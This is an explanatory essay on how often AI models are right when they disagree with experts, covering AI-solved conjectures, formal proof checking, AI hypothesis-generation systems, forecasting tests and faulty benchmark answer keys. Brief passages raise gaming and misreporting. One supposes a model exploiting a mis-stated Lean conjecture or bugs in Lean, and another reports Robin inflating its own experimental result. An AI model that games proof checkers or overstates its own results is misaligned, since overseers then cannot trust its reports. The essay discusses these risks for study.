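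Counting the famous conjectures that AI has proved and disproved would be a poor way to estimate how often experts are wrong. AI may disprove false conjectures sooner than it proves true ones, because a single counterexample can disprove a general claim, while a proof has to cover every case.

### How often the candidates were wrong

The headline results are the successes from a much larger number of attempts. In early 2026 Google DeepMind gave 700 problems posed by Erdős, all listed as open on a website, to a system based on its Gemini model. The system filtered its own answers before people saw them, but 137 of the 200 candidate solutions that mathematicians graded were still fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but didn't answer the question Erdős had meant to ask. The remaining 13, or 6.5%, correctly answered the intended question, but for most of these the answer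 was already in the literature.

OpenAI had run into the same problem the previous October. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that an OpenAI manager said GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, which was useful, but the experts who wrote those papers already had the answers.

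A smaller test suggests how hard it is to spot wrong proofs. In February OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems that specialists had set for a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the correctness of answers to such problems as hard to establish without expert review. After expert feedback, the company thought at least five of the ten attempts were probably right. It had initially believed another attempt, which turned out to be wrong.

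By October the models were much better. OpenAI had given its internal model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. If each family answered one of the problems, the success rate was about 9%. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published only what it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved more. The 9% also doesn't distinguish between failing to solve a problem and announcing a false solution, which is much more serious.

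The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts and revised another 14. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the main argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction used in the other two. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the 722 released, which is a lower bound on the share with mistakes, since one day isn't long enough to read them all. At the end of November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the others to be correct or fixable, but thought that some would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

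Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Willison (2026) had raised a similar point in August, when OpenAI published ten results with a Lean certificate for each. OpenAI put the computing cost of finding them at around $2,000 but didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

These omissions don't affect whether a checked proof is correct. The Jacobian counterexample would be just as valid if Fable 5 had failed a million times before finding it. But the omissions matter a great deal to anyone who takes the successes as a reason to believe the model's next, unchecked claim. Even a full list of failures wouldn't show how often the model is right when it disagrees with experts, since most open problems don't involve contradicting anyone.

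### What a proof checker certifies

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes this as a shift of trust. Readers no longer have to trust whoever wrote the proof, only the small core program that checks each step, but someone still has to read the statement.

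The one-variable Jacobian conjecture shows how much a slip like this can matter. The conjecture concerns ordinary numbers and others like them, in which repeatedly adding 1 to itself never gives 0. Suppose somebody left out this condition when writing the conjecture in Lean. A model could then choose an arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0 and offer the polynomial *x* + *x*². Its derivative is 1 + 2*x*, which is always 1 in this arithmetic, but it sends both 0 and 1 to 0. Lean would correctly accept this as a counterexample to the statement as written, but no mathematician believed that statement.

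The gap between the formal statement and the announced result is usually smaller. OpenAI's Lean proof about the exponential time hypothesis establishes a slightly slower speed than the paper does, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out, but it is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. The matrix multiplication paper allows procedures that use division, while the Lean proof covers only those that don't. That gap is probably harmless too for ordinary numbers, because Strassen showed in the 1970s that division doesn't reduce the number of multiplications needed for this kind of task over infinite number systems such as the real numbers.

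Recognising that a gap between a formal statement and the original is harmless still takes someone who knows the subject. Harvey and van der Hoeven, for instance, proved their theorem for an abstract computer that uses tapes. Lean's *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)* states it for one that uses stacks of symbols, and adds a note explaining that two stacks can simulate one tape with only a constant-factor difference in speed. Without that argument, a proof of the formal statement wouldn't establish the original theorem.

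The software also carries some risk. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* warns that Lean is still maturing and may contain bugs that AI systems could exploit. For its collection of open problems, Epoch includes a solution in the main results only after a mathematician has confirmed it. The risk hardly matters for the Jacobian counterexample, because Isabelle has also checked it and the collision can be verified with a few lines of arithmetic. For a proof hundreds of pages long that nobody fully understands, Lean may be the only thorough check available, but passing that check is still a much better reason to believe the proof than the model's own confidence.

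### Correct without being understood

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg thinks a counterexample shows little about understanding. Mathematicians can check the Jacobian map without any idea of how someone might have thought of it. Its hidden cubic suggests that it wasn't a lucky guess, but doesn't show whether Fable 5 started from the cubic or found the formulas another way. Impagliazzo reacted similarly after his hypothesis was overturned. He told AFP that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof, because that thinking is often worth more than the solution.

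If the map sends three points to one place, the conjecture is false, even if the model found the map without understanding the area. But understanding would matter for the next dispute. A mathematician who refutes a famous conjecture usually understands the area better than most, so her colleagues have some reason to trust her hunches about related questions. If a model succeeded mainly by trying many ideas and discarding the failures, its guesses about those questions may be no better than before.

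The instructions also make these results look less like spontaneous dissent. Mowshowitz quotes the prompt behind OpenAI's October results, which told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it". The model therefore had a reason to look for both proofs and disproofs, and it didn't start from the assumption that the experts were wrong. A user who asks a chatbot for its opinion of a conjecture usually gets neither the long search nor the check, as Cook found with the Jacobian conjecture.

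### A formula for gluons

Credit is divided differently in a physics case from February 2026. Gluons are particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use quantities called amplitudes to calculate how they scatter. Each gluon has one of two spins relative to its motion, written as plus or minus. Textbook arguments had led physicists to assume that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when one gluon is minus and all the others are plus.

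The physicists Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger were the first in this project to doubt this. They noticed that the usual argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way, and calculated nonzero amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, which gave extremely complicated expressions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, spotted a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model then produced a proof in about 12 hours, which the physicists checked using standard methods for calculating amplitudes.

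So experts raised the dissent, and the AI generalized it. The old rule still holds in ordinary conditions, because the special alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions. Although the result is about particles, it could be confirmed mathematically, without an experiment, because the formula follows from the accepted theory of the strong force. If the model's output had contradicted that theory, algebra alone could not have shown that the output was right.

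## Can combining separate fields yield a true conclusion that no expert holds?

A reader can reach a true conclusion that no expert holds by combining facts from fields whose experts don't read each other's work. A model trained on text could do the same without making any observations of its own. Outside mathematics, though, such a conclusion usually starts as a guess that someone has to test by experiment.

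### Fish oil and cold fingers

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers narrow so much that the blood almost stops flowing. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested that fish oil might help. He had examined no patients. *EpiphaNet*, an article about a later search tool, describes how he got there:

1. In the literature on Raynaud's, he found a few reports that patients' blood was unusually thick and their red blood cells unusually stiff.
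2. He then searched for articles about these properties of blood that didn't mention Raynaud's in their titles. They showed that eating fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
3. Fish oil therefore changes the blood in the opposite direction from the disease, so it might relieve the symptoms.

The two literatures didn't cite each other. Swanson, who also linked magnesium to migraine, called such unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes how others built on his work.

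Swanson's method is an exception to the premise that a model can produce only knowledge that experts already have. Experts had published every fact he used, but none of them had drawn the conclusion.

Swanson's conclusion didn't follow with certainty from his two facts. Both could be true and fish oil still useless, for example if thick blood is a result of Raynaud's and not a cause. By contrast, in the two-step questions that Abreu and colleagues gave their model, such as naming the capital of someone's country of birth, the answer has to be right if both facts are.

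DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, tested the idea on 32 patients, who took capsules of fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. After six weeks, the median time before cooling brought on an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes in the fish-oil group. Only patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease benefited. Among patients who had an attack in the first test, cooling no longer brought one on at a later visit in five of the 11 on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. These numbers are small, and if the oils made no difference and six of the 20 patients were going to improve anyway, at least five of the six would be in the fish-oil group about 12% of the time.

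Later evidence has not settled the matter. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, including three of fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements, but it describes most of the trials as poor. The best-known discovery made by reading is therefore a good hypothesis that may not be true, supported by one small trial.

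The conclusion about fish oil and Raynaud's also contradicted no experts, since those in both fields had no opinion about the connection. Combining literatures produces disagreement with experts only when the conclusion conflicts with something they already believe.

### Too many connections

Most connections of this kind yield no discovery. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) describes a network of 112,805 diseases, genes, drugs and other terms from almost 13 million records of medical articles, in which two terms are linked if they appear in the same record. Nearly every term is linked to at least one very common term, such as "blood", which is linked to most of the others. Almost every term is therefore indirectly connected to almost every other, and the hard part is choosing which connections to investigate.

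Wren scored each direct link by how much more often two terms occur together than chance would predict:

score = share of records with both terms ÷ (share with the first × share with the second)

Two unrelated terms that each appear in 10% of records will appear together in 1%, for a score of 1. For an indirect connection, Wren took the score of the weaker link in each chain and averaged those scores over all the chains. This measure ranked fish oil 1,512th on the list for Raynaud's, while counting shared terms ranked it 1,025th. Wren suggests that the low rank partly reflects how little research followed the 1989 trial. Even so, a laboratory testing either list in order would have tried more than a thousand other ideas first.

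These scores ignore what the articles say about the two terms. Swanson's argument depended on the direction of the effect, because a food that made blood thicker would have scored just as high but would probably have made Raynaud's worse. A language model can take the direction into account, so it should be much better at choosing among possible links.

### What held up in the laboratory

Laboratories have tested the choices of two systems built on language models: Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, and Co-Scientist, from Google. Each uses several copies of a model to search the literature, propose hypotheses and rank them. Nature published papers on both systems in May 2026. The numbers below come from the earlier 2025 versions, *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues) and *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues).

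| System and task | Proposals | Tested | Reported successes | Already in print |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robin, eye disease, first round | 30 | 5 | Y-27632 | The drug's effect on the relevant cells |
| Robin, eye disease, second round | not given | 10 | ripasudil | The effect of a similar drug |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | 30 shown to experts | 5 | 3 | Earlier evidence for the successful drugs |
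| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, new ideas only | a ranked list | 3 | 1 | Research on the drug's target in leukaemia |
| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | 3 targets chosen by experts | 3 | 2 | Use of one of the drugs against cancer |

All of these tests used cells or miniature tissues, not patients. Nature Asia notes that Robin's treatments still need preclinical and clinical trials.

Robin received only the name of a disease, dry macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. It suggested helping some cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and then proposed drugs that might do so. One of the papers it had found already showed that the drug Y-27632 had this effect in these cells. Robin's contribution was to connect this effect with the disease and, in the second round, to suggest ripasudil, a related drug that Japan had approved for glaucoma.

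Robin also analysed the results and calculated that ripasudil increased the clearing of debris 7.5-fold, while human analysts calculated a 1.75-fold increase. The drug worked in both analyses, but the difference is a good reason not to let a system evaluate its own hypotheses. FutureHouse's researchers told The Scientist, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that ripasudil was not yet comparable to AlphaGo's move 37. FutureHouse (2025) has since reported tests in human retinal cells and a second candidate, KL001, which works through the cells' daily rhythm. As far as its researchers know, nobody had proposed that mechanism before.

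Three of the five drugs tested from Co-Scientist's first list for leukaemia inhibited cancer cells. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many drugs picked at random would have done the same. One of the three, binimetinib, had already had limited success in a trial with leukaemia patients. Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against the disease, and one of three, a compound called KIRA6, worked.

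They emphasise that KIRA6 was 18 times as potent against one type of leukaemia cell as against non-cancerous cells. A concentration of 10 nanomolar halved the growth of the leukaemia cells, while the non-cancerous cells required 180. But two of the other three leukaemia types required 870 and 1,750, so KIRA6 harmed non-cancerous cells at lower concentrations than it harmed those two types. It may be useful against some leukaemias, but this is an early result.

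Co-Scientist's most striking success was on the question of how certain stretches of bacterial DNA spread between very different species. These stretches can build their own protein shell but need a tail from a virus to get into another cell. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had found the answer but hadn't published it. The group gave Co-Scientist the same question, and after two days its top-ranked hypothesis was that the DNA uses tails from many different viruses. Penadés said his group had needed years to reach that hypothesis, according to Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

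Here too, much of the answer had already been published. The material given to Co-Scientist included a 2023 paper in which the same group showed that these stretches of DNA take tails from viruses. At the time, the researchers thought the DNA could only use tails from viruses infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also use tails floating outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because its reasoning left out the supposed restriction that had held the experts back.

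If so, of these cases, this one comes closest to a correct dissent, because the experts had believed something false and the model's answer didn't follow that belief. But a system that overlooks what experts believe will also overlook it when they are right. The group also knew which question to ask and that it had an answer.

Other systems have had mixed results or are harder to assess. *When AI Does Science* (2025) checked three claims about radiation biology by Kosmos, another automated scientist, using simple tests such as whether randomly chosen genes predicted the outcome equally well. One claim was well supported, one was uncertain and one was false. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a system generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast, and robots tested some of those concerning five amino acids. The tests found several interactions, according to The Brighter Side of News'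 *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. But the hypotheses came from a program that searches for logical rules in a database, and the language model only helped to design the experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a molecular biology discovery by a system of 950 Claude agents. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports doubts about crediting such discoveries to the AI alone, since science depends on collaboration and a growing set of tools.

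Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that the evidence for systems that revise their hypotheses after experiments is still often anecdotal. Tests in biology, unlike those in mathematics, are slow and expensive, and their results only partly answer the question. A biological hypothesis therefore has to be fairly likely to be right before anyone will test it.

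### Why so few of these hypotheses are dissent

Experts chose which of Co-Scientist's proposed leukaemia drugs to test, and they probably favoured ideas they already found plausible. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that 26 models had generated from the problems in the scientists' own recent papers. The more a hypothesis resembled their own ideas, the more likely they thought it was to be true, the less novel they found it, and the more willing they were to adopt it. This preference may be partly justified, because the scientists know their subjects, but it makes a hypothesis that contradicts the experts less likely to be tested.

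Scientists seldom propose that something has no effect, and every model also did so even less often. Bao and colleagues blame the bias towards positive results in scientific publishing. Much dissent consists of claims that something has no effect, such as that a standard treatment doesn't work, so a model that combines literatures to propose new effects will add to what experts believe much more often than it contradicts them.

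### Predicting results before anyone publishes them

Forecasts allow a more direct comparison between models and experts, because both must answer before they see the result. BrainBench, a neuroscience test that researchers at University College London introduced in 2024, pairs genuine summaries of recent studies with versions in which the researchers changed the result. On average, language models picked the genuine summary 81% of the time, and human experts 63%.

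The researchers calculated which version each model assigned the higher probability as text, rather than asking the models for an opinion. Imitation training teaches models to estimate this probability. Models that had only been pretrained even did better than their chat versions. This is good evidence for Cunningham's idea that a model's predictions can reveal more than its answers to direct questions.

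Later tests have covered other fields.

| Test | Models | Experts | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrainBench, neuroscience (2024) | 81% | 63% | 50% |
| Which of two AI research ideas works better (2025) | 64% | 49% | 50% |
| SciPredict, physics, chemistry and biology (2026) | 14% to 26% | about 20% | varies |

In the second test, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), the model that beat the experts had extra training on the results of earlier papers and could search the literature. It also did better than chance on unpublished ideas. But the experts did no better than chance, so a model could beat them without being very accurate. The paper can't rule out that the model relied on superficial features of the ideas.

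If a model forecasts better than an expert, it will be right more often than she is when they disagree. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, add nothing to the gap between them. The whole gap comes from the remaining questions:

model's accuracy − expert's accuracy = share only the model gets right − share only the expert gets right

Out of 100 BrainBench questions, the model gets 19 wrong and a typical expert gets 37 wrong. If they never miss the same question, they disagree on 56 questions, and the model is right on 37 of those, or 66%. Any overlap in their mistakes raises that percentage. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on about seven questions, and the model is right on 30 of the 42 questions where they disagree, or 71%.

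This result doesn't extend to disputes with a consensus. If the model's mistakes are independent of the expert's, it contradicts her on 81% of the questions she gets wrong and 19% of those she gets right, a likelihood ratio of about 4. When experts are wrong 37% of the time, the model is therefore right in most of its disputes with them. If they were wrong only 1% of the time, it would be right in about 4%. BrainBench covers results that were new, on which experts had no settled view, and compares the models with individuals answering alone.

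*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, with 405 questions about experiments published after March 2025. Many asked for a number or an explanation instead of a choice between options. The best models still did slightly better than the experts, with 26% accuracy against 20%. But when a question has many possible answers, both sides can be wrong, and at these accuracies they usually are. So when they disagree, even the better forecaster may be a poor guide to what will happen.

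The experts' one clear advantage was in judging which results they could predict. Sehwag and colleagues asked experts and models to rate how predictable each result was without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought only an experiment could tell, and about 80% of the time when they thought the result was highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. In BrainBench, however, models were more accurate when they were more confident, so this weakness may depend on how researchers measure confidence. The SciPredict models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also about a year old.

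These ratings help in judging how much an expert's disagreement should count against a model. If she says that a result follows from established principles, a model that contradicts her would need to be right more than 80% of the time on such questions to have the better record. If she says that nobody could know without trying, her disagreement gives little reason to doubt the model, though the model probably doesn't know either.

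### When the evidence contradicts expected biology

A model that uses the literature to challenge a consensus has to identify conflicting findings and reason from them to a conclusion that its training makes unlikely. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) tested this in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, using puzzles about 12 fictional laboratories. Some laboratories had accidentally reversed all their records, so increases appeared as decreases, and the model had to work out which laboratories had made this mistake.

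Each clue compared two laboratories' reports of the same experiment. If the reports agreed, either both laboratories had reversed records or neither did. If the reports disagreed, exactly one laboratory had reversed records. Each puzzle had 22 such clues and also gave the correct status of two laboratories, for a total of 24 constraints. The best answer satisfied 23 of the 24, one other answer satisfied 22, and the rest satisfied at most 21.

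Zeevi and colleagues then wrote the clues as ordinary scientific reports. In one version, the rival answer fitted expected biology much better. For example, two laboratories might both report that a treatment resembling a viral infection lowered an immune signal that it normally raises. A biologist would suspect that both laboratories had reversed their records. In a neutral version, the researchers switched the direction of both reports in some pairs. The laboratories still agreed or disagreed as before, so the logic was the same, but expected biology no longer favoured either answer.

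The table shows how often two models found the best answer in 48 puzzles.

| How the model received the puzzle | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraints stated directly | 90% | 96% |
| Reports, with expected biology favouring the rival | 65% | 27% |
| Reports, with neutral biology | 77% | 79% |
| Biology favouring the rival, plus a request to formalise the problem | 88% | 44% |
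| The same, plus a statement that the experiments were paired | 85% | 92% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the rival answer in 71% of the puzzles when expected biology favoured it, and in 2% in the neutral version. The difference for GPT-5.6 Sol was smaller and could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 was affected even more than Opus 5. It never found the best answer when expected biology favoured the rival, but found it 69% of the time in the neutral version.

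Choosing the expected answer can be reasonable science. The best answer beat its rival by only one constraint, while the rival made 15 to 21 more reports agree with expected biology. A careful biologist might find one odd result easier to believe than many. Zeevi and colleagues accept that following the constraints isn't always more scientific. Their puzzles are also artificial, and the "expected" biology came from a language model, not biologists.

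Still, the test shows how a model could miss evidence against a consensus even when it can reason about that evidence. If it interprets conflicting reports in whatever way preserves the accepted view, it will seldom notice when that view is wrong. Opus 5 did far better when it was told in one sentence that two laboratories had performed each experiment, even though the sentence didn't identify the pairs. Someone looking for such evidence could therefore ask a model to list which findings are comparable, and what each comparison implies, before asking for an overall conclusion. An expert can check that list against the original papers.

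## When models and experts disagree, how often is the model right?

When people investigate a disagreement between a model and an expert over a question that should have a definite answer, they now usually find that the model was right or the question was faulty. But nearly all of this evidence comes from disputes with individual experts, which the investigators settled using knowledge their field already accepted. On questions of judgement, expert opinion is often the only standard, so tests count every disagreement with it as an error, even if the model is right.

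### Mistakes in the answer key

Most AI benchmarks count every departure from an expert-written answer key as the model's error. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 502 questions from four physics benchmarks, and the automatic graders rejected its answers to 250 of them. Physics PhD students then decided what was at fault in each case.

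They attributed only 12 of the 250 rejections to errors by the model. In another 95, the model's answer agreed with the key but the grader failed to notice. One grader rejected *P*/(3√6) as the tension in a rope because the key had √6*P*/18, which is equal. Excluding these 95 cases leaves 155 real disagreements, and in 143 of them (92%) the question or the key was faulty.

Some of the faulty answers in the key are easy to spot. One question, about the angles between stars as seen by two observers, asked for one minus a cosine, divided by one minus another cosine. The key gave −√2 and the model gave 2 − √2. No cosine is greater than one, so the result can't be negative and the key must be wrong. According to the reviewer, whoever wrote the solution had the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last step.

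The model wasn't right in all 143 disputes, though, because the count includes questions that were ambiguous or left out necessary information. The model's answer sometimes identified the problem. One question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector and offered three possible times, but gave no speed or distance. The key gave 33 nanoseconds, while the model answered that the time couldn't be determined from the information given. In other cases, the model's answer and the key may reflect different readings of the question.

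For two other benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues had specialists examine questions regardless of whether the model had apparently failed them. CritPt has 70 research-level challenges. The specialists had the time and expertise to examine 56, and found 21 faulty challenges and five errors by the model. They examined all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and similar materials, and found 30 faulty questions and two errors by the model. Here too, the model was not necessarily right when a question was faulty. For example, one CritPt challenge asked for an energy without saying which of two common conventions it used, and the results differ by a factor of four.

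The count of 12 model errors is probably less exact than it looks. The students could see the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them. When two students reviewed the same question, they disagreed in 56 of 196 cases, including 22 about whether the model was at fault. A third review settled each disagreement.

GPT-5.6 Sol did make some persistent mistakes. In all four attempts at one problem, it correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

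Answer keys in chemistry and biology have similar problems. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions written by experts to be too hard for current models. In 2025 FutureHouse, the organisation behind Robin, used a literature-search agent and independent experts to check the 321 text-only questions in these two subjects, and found that 29% of the official answers conflicted with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that about half were supported and about a fifth depended on interpretation. The exam's creators then checked biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. They put the rate of expert disagreement at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count, so the error rate depends partly on how many experts must disagree with an answer.

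FutureHouse compared the answers with published research, so a model that contradicted a faulty answer could simply have been agreeing with most of the field. A model could also have made the same mistake as the answer key. One official answer said an opened ampoule of medicine could be used for up to an hour, but FutureHouse and an independent expert read the pharmacy standard as requiring immediate use. FutureHouse noted that a slide available online can mislead AI research tools and may also have misled the question's author. An audit limited to disagreements between models and the key would miss errors that both share.

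Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops its own models, reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain because the available experts and evidence couldn't settle them. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the revised questions, and another group of experts made the final decision.

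On questions whose original wording or answer had been wrong, eight leading models scored an average of 30 to 40 percentage points higher after the revision. They must have given the corrected answer to at least that share of these questions. This helps to separate whether the answer key is wrong from whether the model's alternative is right, which audits often combine. However, some of the gain probably came from clearer questions, so the models may have been right less often when they first disagreed with the key.

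Expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%, about eight times the earlier estimate.

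*FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary on the update, describes many of the errors as lost signs, off-by-one counts, and mistakes in the code that checked the answers. It also says that GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find them.

### Why these disputes favour the model

An answer key usually contains one expert's answer, and often nobody else has worked through the problem. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to fully verify a question's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. A mistake can therefore stay in an answer key for years, even if experts would have corrected it within weeks in a textbook.

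The questions are also definite, which suits current models. Ansari and colleagues also applied GPT-based agents to several open problems in theoretical physics and hadn't fully solved any of them. OpenAI's models have had more success with open problems in mathematics, but they still fail on more of them than they solve.

As a model improves, the answer key is wrong in a larger share of the cases where the two disagree, even if the key hasn't changed. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 50 of them, and the model never repeats one of the key's wrong answers. The model then disagrees with the key on all 50. Its only other disagreements are its own mistakes on the remaining 950 questions, and a stronger model makes fewer of those.

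| How often the model is wrong when the key is right | Disputes where the key is right | Disputes where the key is wrong | Share where the key is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 2% | 19 | 50 | 72% |

An auditor who reviews the disputes will mostly find mistakes by the model if the model is weak, and mistakes in the answer key if it is strong. This is probably a large part of why GPT-5.6 Sol did so well in the physics audit.

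The selection process for Humanity's Last Exam also concentrated errors, because a question was eligible only if leading models failed it. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 5% of them with wrong answers, and models correctly answer 80% of the rest. The filter removes 760 of the 950 questions with correct answers but keeps all 50 with wrong answers, so the share with wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21%.

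Finally, auditors usually choose which disputes to review. On two of the four physics benchmarks, including the one drawn from Humanity's Last Exam, they reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to answer correctly in up to five attempts, which excludes most questions it got wrong by chance.

### Errors in published papers

Published papers are a harder test because several people have usually read them closely before publication. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from leading AI conferences and a journal. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs and tables that didn't match the text. A second copy tried to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper.

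The researchers then reviewed all 316 reports on 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, so the checker's precision (the share of its reports that were correct) was 83.2%. To find out how many mistakes the checker missed, they planted 90 errors in papers that members of the team had written, and it found 60% of them. It proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified.

This precision figure may be somewhat too high, because the people who judged the reports had built the checker, and they drew the 60 papers from those in which it had reported at least one potentially serious mistake. Most of the 263 mistakes were minor. People considered 86 of them potentially serious. The checker had marked 76 as potentially serious, including 62 of those 86.

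A model can correct an expert by imitation alone. In one report, a model used as a checker caught a paper's false claim that a dataset contained 30 million pairs, when it contains about 0.3 million. The model had no search tool, so it must have learned the right figure in training.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower precision. It tested models on 83 papers with known mistakes serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the mistakes, and only 6.1% of its reports matched a known one. Some of its other reports may also have been right, but the test counted them as false alarms because nobody had recorded those mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues used different models and papers, and had people judge each report instead of comparing it with a list of known mistakes.

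Both studies used models that are now more than a year old. The FrontierMath audit suggests that models from 2026 are also good at finding such errors, but it doesn't show how many of their flags were right, because the final share of faulty problems was higher than the share first flagged.

### A panel between an AI system and doctors

In medicine, a panel of doctors can judge disagreements between a model and a physician. In 2025 Zeltzer and colleagues published a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* of 461 online urgent-care visits at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. Before each visit, an AI system from the company K Health interviewed the patient by chat and recommended a diagnosis and treatment. The patient then saw a physician, who made the final decision. Other physicians later scored the quality of the AI's recommendations and the physicians' decisions.

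The AI's recommendation and the physician's decision received equal scores in 67.9% of visits. The AI's score was better in 20.8% and the physician's in 11.3%. So when the scores differed, the AI's was better about 65% of the time.

The judges knew which recommendations came from the AI, and K Health funded the study. The visits were for common complaints, such as respiratory and urinary symptoms. K Health's system is a specialised product, so a general chatbot might do better or worse.

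Cedars-Sinai's researchers reported that the AI was better at spotting warning signs, while the physicians were better at getting a fuller history from the patient and adapting their decisions to it. This fits the argument from imitation quite well. The AI did worse where the physician had information it lacked, and better where the physician hadn't applied a known rule, such as ordering a urine culture before prescribing an antibiotic to someone who might have a resistant infection. When the AI did better, it was usually following medical consensus more closely than the physician was.

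### When the experts are the yardstick

A test that uses expert opinion as its answer key marks a model wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with the experts. Suppose the experts are wrong on 100 of 10,000 questions. A model that answers every question correctly will score 99%, while a model that repeats all the experts' errors will score 100%. The physics reviewers avoided this problem by working through the questions again, but nobody can do that for many questions of policy or judgement.

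*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with panels of leading academic economists who had voted on 885 propositions about subjects such as trade and taxation, on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The paper counted a model's answer as accurate if it matched the panel's most common vote. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, matched that vote 64.6% of the time, so by this measure it contradicted the experts on more than a third of the propositions.

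The individual economists matched their own panel's most common vote 52.4% of the time. If matching that vote counts as being right, a typical economist is wrong nearly half the time and less reliable than the model. But this measures how typical someone's opinions are. If 40% of a panel choose "agree" and the rest divide their votes among the other options, 60% of the experts count as wrong. Gürdal and Torul acknowledge that the measure conflates agreeing with the dominant view and being correct.

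Some of the models' apparent disagreements with the economists were only differences in degree. The economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1% of their responses, but the models almost never did. A model that answered "agree" when most of the panel strongly agreed was marked wrong. Gemini 3.0 Flash's answer was within one step of the most common vote 95.4% of the time.

The models disagreed with the panels most on questions where the economists were themselves divided or uncertain. That disagreement is hard to count as error, but it isn't a sign of insight either, because a model with no clear majority to imitate would also do worse on those questions. The models' stated confidence was little guide to how often they matched the panels. Grok 4.1 matched them least often, at 45.2%, but reported an average confidence of 8.4 out of 10.

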